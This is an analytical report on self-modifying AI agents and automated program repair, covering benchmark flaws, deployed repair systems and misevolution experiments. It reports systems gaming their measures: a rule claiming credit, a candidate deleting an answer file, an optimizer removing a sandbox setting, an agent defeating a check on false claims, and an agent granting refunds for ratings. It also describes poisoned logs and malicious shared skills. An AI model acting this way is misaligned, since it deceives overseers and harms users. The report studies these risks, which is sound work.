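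The RRSI experiments used repeated runs to set a noise threshold. They also measured the unchanged harness again in the same period as the new one, so changes in the test servers can't explain the gains. Four rival methods with the same number of candidates also did well on the search tasks, but several of them scored below the original harness on other benchmarks. RRSI's smaller, more consistent gains are probably closer to what a careful loop can achieve when its users' requests change.

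### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

Some of these gains, and many of the earlier results for self-rewriting agents, were measured on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it no longer measured coding ability well. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) and *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder), OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

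That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Here a correct patch fails, which is the reverse of the problem with overfitted patches. If all 82 problems rejected every correct solution that didn't match some hidden detail, an agent that didn't know those details could score at most about 84%. A higher score might then mean the model remembered the original fix.

The audit casts less doubt on comparisons between two harnesses that use the same model, because the faulty tests and the model's training are the same for both. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% is too large for the known faults to explain, and the same search method also improved scores on Polyglot. But a loop that reads the traces of failed tests can infer what a faulty test requires and write that into its harness. Better tools can also help a model reproduce a fix it memorized in training.

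Small differences are therefore much less certain. Live-SWE-agent's gain of 4.8 points amounts to 24 problems, and RRSI's gain of 1.8 points would amount to nine on the full benchmark. Both counts are well below the number of problems known to be faulty. Newer sets of problems, such as SWE-Bench Pro, avoid these faults but also need to be audited.

### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict most on Terminal-Bench. With Claude Opus 4.6, Park and colleagues gained ten points on held-out tasks, while Wang and colleagues gained 1.2. Different starting points probably explain part of the gap, because a harness that limits the model leaves more to repair. AutoSaddler began with a harness that solved only 40.0% of its test tasks, while the bare command line that Wang and colleagues started from solved 63.3% of theirs. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks differed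 and version 2.1 of the benchmark had corrected 28 of them.

The length and care of the search probably also explain some of the difference in gains. Wang and colleagues allowed five rounds, while AutoSaddler used about 1,000 task runs to reach its best development score on GAIA2 and tested promising changes on separate tasks. But a longer search isn't enough by itself, since Tan and colleagues ran 24 rounds and ended with a worse harness.

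The gain also depends on the kind of failure. The model in HarnessBank had one frequent, recognisable defect that code could catch. GPT-5.4 mini was also far from solving every task, yet evolution didn't help it on new tasks, so a weak model alone doesn't guarantee a gain. In the long games and the speed-up projects, the agent met new obstacles as it worked, and revising the harness during the task helped more than preparing it in advance.

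For the office assistant, rewrites are therefore most likely to help with failures that recur in the same form and that the harness can detect, such as empty replies or searches that never reach the right document. If the assistant already handles most requests and its remaining errors have many different causes, retrying a request may help more than another rewrite, as long as there is a way to recognise the right answer.

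## Records from deployed software

Benchmark tasks come with a grader, but a program in daily use has only its own records and the people who work with it, so someone has to decide what counts as a failure and who may approve a repair. Developers of repair systems were making these decisions years before language models could write patches.

### ClearView, which asked nobody

In 2009, Perkins, Kim and colleagues, in *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software*, presented ClearView, which repairs Windows programs while they run. It needs neither the source code nor anyone's consent, and it works in five steps:

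1. **Learn.** ClearView watches normal runs and records conditions that always held, called invariants. For example, a certain position in a list was never negative.
2. **Detect.** Monitors look for two kinds of failure, writing outside the reserved memory and jumping to code that the program should not run. They stop the program when they find one.
3. **Compare.** ClearView adds checks near the point of failure to find invariants that hold in normal runs and break in failing ones.
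4. **Repair.** It writes patches that force a broken invariant to hold again, by changing a value, skipping an operation or leaving a function early.
5. **Observe.** It installs the most promising patch, watches the program, and tries another if the program still fails or crashes.

In one case, the Firefox browser calculated a negative length for a piece of text, and the next operation treated it as a very large positive number. The length had been at least one in every normal run, so ClearView's patch set it to one. This stopped the attack, although one was not the true length of the text.

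DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, hired a company called Sparta to attack ClearView. The attackers had ClearView's source code and its developers' own analysis of its weaknesses. They chose ten defects in Firefox and wrote working exploits for them. ClearView blocked all the attacks, and for seven of the ten defects it also found a patch that let Firefox keep running. It later patched two more, one after it searched a larger part of the program for invariants and the other after it learned from more examples. Patching the last defect required a kind of invariant that ClearView could not express.

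ClearView took an average of 4.9 minutes from the first attack to produce a successful patch. It needed at least four attacks: one to reveal the problem, two to compare invariants and one to try a patch. Perkins and colleagues cite an average of 28 days for human maintainers to develop and distribute such fixes.

Some of ClearView's patches crashed Firefox, and ClearView discarded them. The attackers compared the final patched browser with the original on 57 ordinary web pages that the developers had not seen, and found no difference. They also tried and failed to trigger a patch without an attack, or one that would damage normal browsing. The rules of the exercise did not allow them to take over a machine in the group and have it report false data.

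The 2015 reanalysis of GenProg's patches, co-written by one of ClearView's developers, also covered these repairs. It counted nine of the ten vulnerabilities as successfully patched but described only "at least 4" of the patches as correct. A patch can keep a browser running safely without making it do what its programmers intended.

ClearView could apply patches without approval because the failures it handled were unambiguous. Its monitors never flagged a normal run as a failure, each patch acted only when its invariant was violated, and ClearView could remove a patch without restarting the program. Monitors of this kind would not detect an office assistant booking the wrong day.

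The conditions also favoured ClearView. Before the exercise, its developers had it learn from twelve web pages that used features related to known Firefox vulnerabilities, and they limited the learning to the relevant parts of the program. Loading those pages took 5.2 seconds normally and 1,600 seconds while ClearView was learning. Running all the monitors tripled the loading time of ordinary pages. The patched browsers ran on a small group of test machines, so the exercise produced no record of how the patches performed over months of normal use.

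### Janus Manager, repaired overnight

The closest early counterpart to the calendar assistant's overnight repair comes from a vocational rehabilitation centre in Reykjavik. *Fixing Bugs in Your Sleep* (Haraldsson, Woodward and colleagues, 2017) describes Janus Manager, a 25,000-line program that more than 40 employees use to plan clients' rehabilitation, keep records and produce reports. The centre's small development team added features so quickly that it often released poorly tested code and then spent its time fixing bugs.

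During the day, Janus Manager logs every unplanned exception, an error that interrupts what the program is doing. For each one, it records the user's input, the type of error and the path through the code that led to it. After the last user logs out, it groups the errors by type and location and works through them, starting with the most frequent.

For each error, the system makes random variations of the input, such as another date or a different time format, and adds those that cause the same error to its tests. Genetic improvement then evolves short lists of edits, in generations of 50, until one list passes all the tests or the employees are due back. In the morning the developers receive a report of the errors, the new tests and the possible fixes, with the shortest fix recommended. They can adopt a fix, change it or discard it.

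In six months the system fixed 22 bugs. The developers adopted 14 of the fixes as suggested, removed unnecessary edits from four and made small adjustments to the other four. Users had run into one bug 36 times and six others only once. One failure was enough for the system to fix a bug because an exception comes with its location, so the system did not have to compare many runs to find the faulty part.

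Haraldsson and colleagues report that nobody found any other bugs in released versions during that time, and that the system roughly halved maintenance costs. Both claims come from the developers, and the first is weaker than it sounds because the log recorded only exceptions, so it missed any wrong result that the program stored without raising one.

The generated tests have the same gap, because they count a repair as correct if the exception no longer occurs. Haraldsson and colleagues acknowledge that this may give developers false confidence, and rely on the morning review to catch mistakes.

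One accepted fix shows how hard such mistakes are to catch. Employees sometimes searched for a free meeting room without entering a time, and the program failed. The new code assumes 8:00 AM whenever it cannot read the time. This works for an empty field, but the code would also turn "7 PM" into 8:00 AM, with no exception to log.

In another case, the search replaced a line that expected hours and minutes with one that expected hours, minutes and seconds. By itself, the new line would accept the input that had failed but reject the format that had worked before. The developers adjusted this fix by hand. Haraldsson and colleagues do not follow the 22 fixes after adoption, so it is unclear how many survived later changes to the program.

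### Repairnator and SapFix

Repairnator, a French and Swedish research project, sent patches to programmers who, unlike the developers at the rehabilitation centre, had not asked for help. It monitored open-source Java projects whose servers compile the code and run the tests after every change. When tests failed, Repairnator reproduced the failure and ran several repair programs, one of them based on GenProg's algorithm. A member of the Repairnator team checked any patch it found, and the Java project's developers decided whether to merge it into their code.

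The program repair bot Repairnator had poor results at first. *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (Urli and Seinturier, 2018) reports that it produced patches for 15 bugs from 11,523 test failures in 1,609 projects. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) reports that no patch from the bot's main run in 2017 was both good enough and early enough to compete with a human fix. Low-quality patches usually repaired only one faulty input, which is the most extreme form of overfitting.

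The second run, in the first half of 2018, went better. Repairnator processed 6,173 failures and drafted 102 patches. The team proposed 12 of them, and developers merged five. (One passage in the paper says that the bot drafted 12 patches, apparently meaning those it proposed.)

On the day of Repairnator's first success, a project's tests failed at about 12:30 p.m. Repairnator detected the failure at 1:08 and produced a patch ten minutes later. A team member had checked the patch by 1:35, and the developer merged it at 2:10, remarking that he thought he had already fixed the problem.

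The seven unmerged patches may still have been correct. Some project owners never replied, and others asked for further changes that the bot could not make. A merge shows that a developer found a patch acceptable, but does not prove that the patch was correct. Monperrus and colleagues do not report whether the five merged patches stayed in place.

The developers also did not know that a machine had written the patches. Repairnator submitted them as Luc Esape, an invented junior engineer with a profile picture, because earlier research had found that programmers accept identical contributions less readily from bots than from people. The disguise removed that prejudice from the experiment, but it also withheld information that a reviewer might reasonably use. Five merges out of twelve is therefore a poor guide to how often developers would merge patches from an openly labelled agent.

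The records from ClearView, Janus Manager and Repairnator are detailed enough to separate the stages between a failure and a repair in use:

| | ClearView | Janus Manager | Repairnator, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures it worked on | 10 defects | 22 bugs | 6,173 test or build failures |
| Repairs that passed its automatic checks | 7, later 9 | 22 | 102 |
| Repairs that people judged good | At least 4, in a later analysis | 14 as written, 8 after changes | 12, by the bot's own team |
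| Repairs put into use | 7, on test machines | 22 | 5 |
| Who approved them | Nobody | The centre's developers | Each project's developers |

Janus Manager's perfect rate and Repairnator's rate of less than one in a thousand are weak evidence of the quality of the two searches, because their tasks differed. Janus Manager repaired short functions, 26 lines long on average, in a single program whose developers wanted the repairs. Repairnator tried to fix whatever failures occurred in projects it had no prior information about.

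Facebook built a similar system for its own apps. Sapienz tests them automatically and reports crashes, and SapFix proposes repairs. Facebook states in *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* that engineers always decide whether to deploy a fix, and that some of SapFix's patches had passed human review and gone into production in a very large codebase. The announcement does not report how many patches engineers rejected. About three quarters of Sapienz's reports led to fixes written by people, so that figure is not SapFix's success rate.

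### What changed with language models

By 2025, companies could assign bugs to an agent that reads code and tries out possible fixes. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) describes Passerine, an agent that can view and edit files, search Google's shared code repository, compile programs, and run their tests. Its developers kept it simple so that its results would serve as a baseline for such agents on GITS-Eval, a set of 178 bugs from Google's own work.

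In GITS-Eval, bugs reported automatically were about as complex as those in SWE-bench Lite, while bugs reported by people were more complex. A loop that learns only from error logs therefore begins with the easier kind of bug, and its success rate on logged crashes will probably overstate how well it handles bugs that people report. The study also evaluates repairs on a collected set of bugs, so unlike Repairnator's record, it cannot show how many patches engineers would merge during ordinary work.

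Salesforce applied the idea to text components, using reviewers' comments as evidence. Contributors there write skills for AI agents with the help of a generator, which is itself a skill with instructions for producing others. Reviewers kept making the same comments on the skills. Sechdeva's *Closing the Loop* describes a weekly process that turns those comments into changes to the generator.

The process starts only if contributors have merged at least 15 new skills and no earlier proposal is still waiting. It collects the reviewers' comments, uses a language model to combine those with the same meaning, and ranks them by frequency and severity. An editing agent then makes at most five improvements and changes at most 100 lines.

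The edited generator has to pass three kinds of test. The first uses 20 requests to check whether a generated skill activates when it should, in competition with more than 80 others. The second applies 21 fixed rules about names, formats and the like. In the third, language models grade the quality of the instructions. Any regression ends the attempt. Otherwise, the process submits a draft to a human reviewer.

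The process made changes in only two of its first six rounds. The first round fixed basic omissions in the generator's main instructions, and the sixth edited only supporting files. Sechdeva concludes that the system was running out of things to fix, and notes that three of the rounds stopped because there was too little new material.

That is one possible reason, but the process requires 15 merged skills, so a quiet week among contributors would also stop it. Reviewers may also have tired of repeating themselves. If reviewers had also judged a few new skills made with the old generator, without knowing which version made each skill, their judgments would have shown whether the new generator was better.

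Before the seventh round, Salesforce changed its formatting conventions, but the generator kept giving outdated advice. Reviewers flagged the problem in five submissions, so people had noticed the drift, although Sechdeva writes that the system detected it when no person did. The process examined 34 submissions, found ten recurring complaints and made five changes. It usefully combined the reviewers' separate comments, but it depended on reviewers continuing to read the submissions.

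Changes to the core collection of skills still need a person's approval. Less risky files, such as test data and bot settings, are already accepted without that approval if they pass the automatic tests and a review bot, and if someone has resolved every comment. Salesforce hopes eventually to make human review optional for the core skills too, so it has started a second loop that adjusts the review bot based on which of its suggestions people follow or dispute and which problems they find that the bot missed. The first round made four changes to the bot.

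### Agents that rewrite their own skills

Ordinary users can now get agents that do some of this by themselves. Zhou and colleagues survey fourteen such products, each included because it has a documented way to keep what it learns. The products did not have to show that this helps, so the survey records what they can change but provides little evidence about the results.

The products differ most in when a person sees a change. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, drafts memories and skills from past work but applies them only with approval. Anthropic's Claude Code writes its notes about a repository directly, and users can read and edit them afterwards. GitHub Copilot attaches a source to each fact it stores, checks the fact against the current code before using it, and drops unused entries. This check replaces advance approval and works for a fact about a file, but it would be difficult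 to do for general advice.

A few products allow changes to more of the harness. Prime Agent can revise its prompts, skills, memory and sub-agent specifications, and it keeps a history so that users can undo a revision. DeepSeek Harness lets users rearrange a running agent's capabilities through plugins and saved settings. Zhou and colleagues argue that undoing a change properly also requires restoring the search indexes and settings that depended on it. Deleting a bad skill file, for example, would not be enough if other components had already adapted to it.

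Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, creates skills from its experience and updates them later. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues found no documented mechanism by which it changes its own control code or model. A new skill can still affect what the agent does with a user's files, so there is still reason to review it. The survey gives no success rate for these skills and does not list Hermes among its examples of products with an approval step.

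Capability Evolver, also called Evolver, is an add-on for OpenClaw, the assistant that MOSS repairs. According to the developer's claims in the directory listing *Capability Evolver*, by opencloseopenclose, the add-on searches the assistant's recent logs for errors and user corrections. The developer says it can then repair code, record lessons, create new skills and, if it classifies a lesson as critical, change the assistant's core instructions. It saves the changes in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files.

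In its listed steps, Evolver writes a change and then saves it without replaying the failed request or comparing the new version with the old one. MOSS replays the failures and waits for the user's order before it installs anything. For Evolver, the table of risks describes human review as "optional" and recommends only a periodic audit, although one line of the listing describes Evolver as suggesting patches, which might imply that someone has to accept them.

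One risk the developer names, and rates as medium, is that the add-on may fix things that are not broken. The risk is greater in "Mad Dog Mode", the listing's term for running Evolver repeatedly until someone forces it to stop. A person can restore an old file from the saved versions, but only after noticing that something is wrong and working out which of many changes caused it.

The listing omits how many repairs users have kept or undone and whether an assistant fails less often with Evolver. A developer could easily collect these figures, since Git already records each change. Evolver shows that people can install an unreviewed self-repair loop on an ordinary assistant, but without these figures it provides no evidence about whether they should.

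### Approval as a training signal

The clearest public record of what can happen when a system learns from user approval involves changes to model weights rather than to tools or harness code. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and soon withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said it had used users' ratings of answers in training. The results of offline tests and trials with users had both looked good.

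OpenAI's staff reviewed this update before releasing it, so the software was not changing itself unsupervised. The problem got through review because an update with this problem could still do well in the tests and trials. If a model learns to please users, that fault will tend to look like an improvement in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. Adding more users to the trial would make the result more precise but no less misleading.

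An assistant that changes only its tools can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the calendar assistant stops asking what users mean by "3/4/26" and just confirms a date. Users save a few seconds and rate the answer highly, but some miss a meeting a month later. The high rating stays in the log, where it supports the decision to remove the question. To learn from the mistake, the loop would have to connect the rating with the missed meeting.

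Approval by experts is better informed, but it can also reward the wrong thing. Salesforce's review bot could reduce disputed comments by finding real faults more accurately, or by no longer raising objections that contributors dislike. The loop also counts problems that people find and the bot missed, which works against the second outcome as long as people keep looking.

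## Cases and experiments where unreviewed change did harm

A loop can satisfy user ratings, as well as other measures, without serving its purpose. Reports of software doing this go back to the first programs that edited their own rules.

### Changes that met the measure and missed its purpose

Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that could modify its own rules of thumb, gave each rule a number for its worth. A rule's worth rose when it helped make a valuable discovery. In *EURISKO* (1983), Douglas Lenat describes a new rule that soon had almost the highest worth possible, although he couldn't see what it contributed. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a promising result.

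Lenat examined the rule because of its high worth, which would have led a loop without review to keep it. He found such tricks hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually blocked their access to a small part of the program, much as Wu and colleagues did four decades later with their protected evaluator.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar stories about evolutionary search, including two about repairing programs. In one, the goal was to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. The evolved version returned an empty list, which is always in order. In the other, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output in a stored file. One candidate deleted the file, and the scoring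 code then gave it full marks.

Agents built on language models have done similar things. The Self-Taught Optimizer sometimes wrote improvement programs that removed a setting meant to confine the code they ran. In an experiment to reduce false claims of tool use by the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, one variant raised its score by defeating the check for such claims without fixing the problem.

These cases show that a search can satisfy its score without achieving the score's purpose. They also suggest that the problem isn't specific to one technique, because it occurred in Eurisko, genetic search and language models, which have little else in common. But people seldom count the runs in which nothing went wrong, so the cases don't establish how often this happens. Measuring that requires running a fixed number of trials and comparing the changed agent with the original.

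### Experience that weakened refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which unreviewed change did harm. It introduced the term "misevolution" for harmful change that arises from an agent's own updating and requires no attacker.

In one test of memory, researchers had a coding agent work on 50 real bug reports for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then gave the underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, 160 requests for malicious software, with and without those strategies. The model refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, the model neither refused nor fully complied. The strategies came from ordinary bug fixing, and the model's weights had not changed.

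This comparison doesn't show what caused the drop, because the prompt with the strategies was also much longer and encouraged the model to use them to complete the task. Unrelated text of the same length might have weakened the refusals too.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested the effect of length directly. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. With a memory prepared in advance, all seven models carried out more of the harmful requests on all three test sets. For a memory that grew during use, the researchers also ran a control that replaced the experience with an equal length of extra standing instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks the agents carried out.

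| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone therefore explains little of the effect. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which saved experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The experience usually described how to complete a task, such as opening one object and placing another inside it, and included no example of when to stop. Retrieving more of these experiences at once made the agent less safe, even though each was harmless.

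Part of the increase came from agents that had previously failed to do harm only because they wrote their commands in the wrong format. They learned the right format from the experience. Such agents accounted for up to 17% of the examined cases in the browser tests and between 18% and 39% in the household tests. They had become more capable rather than less cautious, though the harm would be the same.

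In a further experiment, the agents also learned from 50 harmful tasks. When their memory included refusals of such tasks, the rate of unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. For example, an office assistant with such a memory might refuse to delete an old meeting because the request resembled one it had rightly refused before.

### How an agent learned to give refunds

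Memory can also change how an agent handles ordinary requests. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent saw three past successes and three past failures before it answered a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best record even though it was bad for the user or the business. None of the models did so without the memory. In one medical case, a patient said they had been shot, and the agent reassured them and suggested deep breathing.

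Shao and colleagues studied how a customer service agent develops the bad habit of offering refunds that nobody asked for. They simulated 100 conversations between the agent and its customers, and tested the agent on ten fixed requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. They found in the log that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

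The design of the memory helps to explain why this happened so quickly. Before each reply, the agent saw the past success rate of every available action. A well-rated refund raised the rate for refunds and made another refund more likely, which could raise the rate again. A safety test at round 50 would have found nothing unusual. Shao and colleagues instead found a gradual decline in models that retrained themselves on their own exercises, which regular tests have a better chance of catching early.

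The sudden change comes from a simulation with only ten test requests, so its timing could differ in another run. The feedback may also have been harsher than real customers' ratings. The evaluator prompt that Shao and colleagues print describes a drone buyer who gives a high score only if the seller lies about the product. In the 40 written cases, the service agent's instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so an agent that pursued ratings was partly following its instructions. But real customers like refunds too, so refunds can earn high ratings even without a biased evaluator.

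### Tools, outside code and workflows

A tool that is safe for the task that prompted it can be dangerous when reused for the next one. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive and could save the tool it wrote, then had to unpack a second archive that might contain a harmful file path. Across eight models, the second task went wrong in 56% to 76% of cases, with an average of 65.5%.

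In slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, the saved tool had a security flaw. In the others, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a necessary check. In one example of the second kind of failure, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

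The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of saving tools, since an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might have made the same mistake. But reuse spreads a mistake to every later task that uses the tool, and the agent may not re-examine code that has worked once.

Agents can also take tools from the internet. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked six models to turn the samples into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28% of them, and two models refused 0.27%, or one sample each. These low rates were measured with a prompt that told the models to rely mainly on the project's description and use the code only for reference. A more careful instruction changed the rates greatly.

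The workflow experiment used AFlow, which searches for better arrangements of model calls. Starting from a single call, it spent 20 rounds improving the agent's score on short programming exercises. In the best arrangement, the model generated three independent answers and then produced a final answer from them. The refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

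Shao and colleagues found that the final step favoured detailed answers. In one case it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over a harmless simulation. Making three attempts may also have lowered the refusal rate. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time, all three would refuse only about 4.8% of the time ($0.363^3$), close to the measured 5.6%. Any selection step that prefers an answer to a refusal would have much the same effect. A reviewer reading the new workflow would have seen three attempts and a selection step, with no sign of danger, so finding the problem required a test with harmful requests.

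### How much the remedies restored

Shao and colleagues tried to repair most of these problems by adding a sentence or two to the prompt. They told agents with memories to treat past experience as reference material and decide independently, and told agents packaging outside code to assess its safety. The final step of the workflow got an instruction to pay attention to safety.

| Problem | Measure | Before the change | After the change | With the remedy |
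|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of past ratings | Unsafe decisions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Outside code, Qwen3-235B | Malicious projects refused | Not applicable | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Outside code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Malicious projects refused | Not applicable | 2.7% | 68.5% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

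The reminders about memory and workflow restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. The reminder about outside code worked much better, though nearly a third of the malicious projects still got through. A useful check must also accept clean projects, and refusal rates on malicious ones don't measure that.

Shao and colleagues propose a two-stage check for tools that agents write themselves. An automatic scan would look for security flaws before a tool enters the library, and a model would judge the tool's safety again whenever the agent reused it in a new setting. The second stage seems necessary, because in nearly half of the unsafe cases the tool had no flaw for a scan to find. But Shao and colleagues did not test either stage, so it is unknown how many unsafe cases the check would prevent or how many good tools it would block.

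The experiments are also small and deliberately difficult. The researchers built the 25 tool cases around known types of security flaw, and each case changes the result by four percentage points. Models did most of the judging, although people also judged the cases about past ratings. The results show that the same kinds of failure occur in many models, but the percentages don't predict how often an ordinary assistant would go wrong.

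### The same tests on newer models

In February 2026 researchers at the same laboratory repeated some of the tests on eleven newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, again used 40 cases about past ratings. Averaging their results over the eleven models gives the following percentages of unsafe decisions:

| Setting | No memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
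|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

The original result was therefore not limited to older models. The comparison without memory matters because, in sales, nearly half of the decisions were unsafe before the agents had learned anything. The reminder worked best in sales, but its effect varied widely between models. It cut the unsafe rates of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro there to zero, while those of two other models rose by 20 points.

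Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe decisions in any setting, with or without memory, but this result doesn't extend to every effect of experience. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the same model carried out harmful requests more often when it had saved experience. It also used its own saved tools unsafely in 40% of Liu and colleagues' cases and accepted 86% of the malicious projects.

Across all eleven models, tool reuse led to unsafe results in 24% to 56% of cases, and the models accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects. Liu and colleagues report a rate of zero for both before self-evolution. The rate for tool reuse had to be zero at that point, because only unsafe results from saved tools count and the agents had not yet saved any. The measured rates are still worrying, but the rise from zero doesn't show how much worse the agents became.

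A safety reminder again had its largest effect on outside code. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 95% of the malicious projects without the reminder and 3% with it, but several other models' results barely changed. The reminder had less effect on saved tools, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 40% and Kimi K2 got worse.

One experiment had a better outcome. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where they could read, post and revise the file that sets out their character and principles. They then tested whether hidden instructions on web pages could make an agent act against its user. On 30 such attacks, the revised file reduced the number that succeeded with every model they tested:

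| Model | Original file | Revised file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 10 |

All four models used the same revised file, which one MiniMax agent had written, so this tests only one successful revision. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the forum's many discussions of security. Safety awareness was the topic of 34 of its 100 most popular posts. Self-modification therefore doesn't always make an agent less safe, and what the agent learns depends heavily on what it reads. Agents that started with strongly cautious instructions also changed their files less.

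### Skills that carry harm into later sessions

These experiments mostly gave the agent its memory in the same prompt as the test. In a deployed system, an unsafe procedure has to get into a skill, and the agent has to find and follow that skill much later. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked each of these steps separately.

In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a project so that it sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. The agent turns the work into a skill. In a later session, somebody asks only for the standard setup, which would be a safe request without the skill, but the agent follows the skill and sends the files again.

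Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternates three groups of malicious tasks with three groups of related harmless ones, and ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carries over between tasks, so any harm in the final session that the unchanged agent would not have caused must come from a skill. They tested four agents, including OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, with several methods of writing skills. This gave 21 combinations, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7.

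All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 then caused harm. A second judge model found harm in 14. That judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.56% of a sample of runs, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The worst method caused harm in 25% to 31% of the final tasks, depending on the agent, while agents with unchanged libraries caused almost no harm.

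Learning also made the agents more useful in 15 combinations, so a check that measured only completed work would have approved many of the dangerous libraries. A skill can do its job well and still contain an unsafe step. Adding harmless tasks to the material used for an update did not remove such steps.

When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, harm in the new session fell from an average of 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience made agents less safe, because the tests were different. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents harmful requests and measured how many they carried out. In Mao and colleagues' test, the final requests were harmless, so any harm had to come from what the agent had kept from earlier tasks.

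To reduce the problem, Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve. When the agent writes a skill, one model marks the unsafe passages, and a second step can only delete or narrow them. When a later task needs a skill, SafeEvolve gives priority to useful skills with low risk and gradually withdraws those that were in use when harm occurred. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also checks that a repaired skill still works on harmless tasks. The researchers compared both with two existing safety tools for OpenClaw and with a version of SafeEvolve based only on usefulness.

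| Protection | Harm in the new session | Useful tasks completed there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Selection by usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but with it the agent completed about a quarter less useful work than with no protection. The variant recovered most of that loss. SecureClaw, which audits the installation and tightens its settings by fixed rules, did slightly better than the variant on both measures. The three harm rates are too close to rank, because each covers 150 tasks and the difference is only six harmful results for SafeEvolve (4.0%), seven for SecureClaw (4.7%) and eight for the variant (5.3%).

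Selecting skills by usefulness alone removed more than half of the harm and gave the best results on useful work. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping a smaller, better library, with safety checks needed for the rest. None of the protections removed all of the harm, and the comparison covers only OpenClaw with two methods of writing skills.

### How attackers can use logs and shared skills

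Attackers can exploit misevolution, though it can also happen without them. A loop that learns from use reads logs containing text from users, websites and incoming messages, so someone who can influence that text may influence the system's next version without access to its code. For example, an invitation sent to the calendar assistant might claim that the company always copies a certain outside address on board meetings. If the assistant saved that claim as a procedure instead of obeying it once, it would expose every later board meeting rather than just one.

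The attacker in Mao and colleagues' experiment could submit nine tasks but couldn't edit the skill library or see the later requests. In two of the combinations, three malicious tasks raised harm in the new session from 16.0% to 35.3%, and all nine raised it to 41.3%. The first three tasks caused most of the increase, so a limit on how much one user can contribute would have to be very strict to prevent it.

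Shared skills extend the problem to people who have never dealt with the attacker. OpenClaw's users exchange skills through a public registry called ClawHub. In *ClawHavoc* (2026), the company Koi Security reported finding 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it examined there, about one in eight. Many looked like useful additions but were designed to get users to install software that steals passwords and other data. People uploaded these skills on purpose, so the case isn't evidence that agents write malicious skills themselves. But a loop that looks for ready-made skills to fix its failures would be choosing from the same registry, and a reminder to check may not protect it. Liu and colleagues report results with a safety reminder for ten models, seven of which still accepted at least 60% of the malicious projects.

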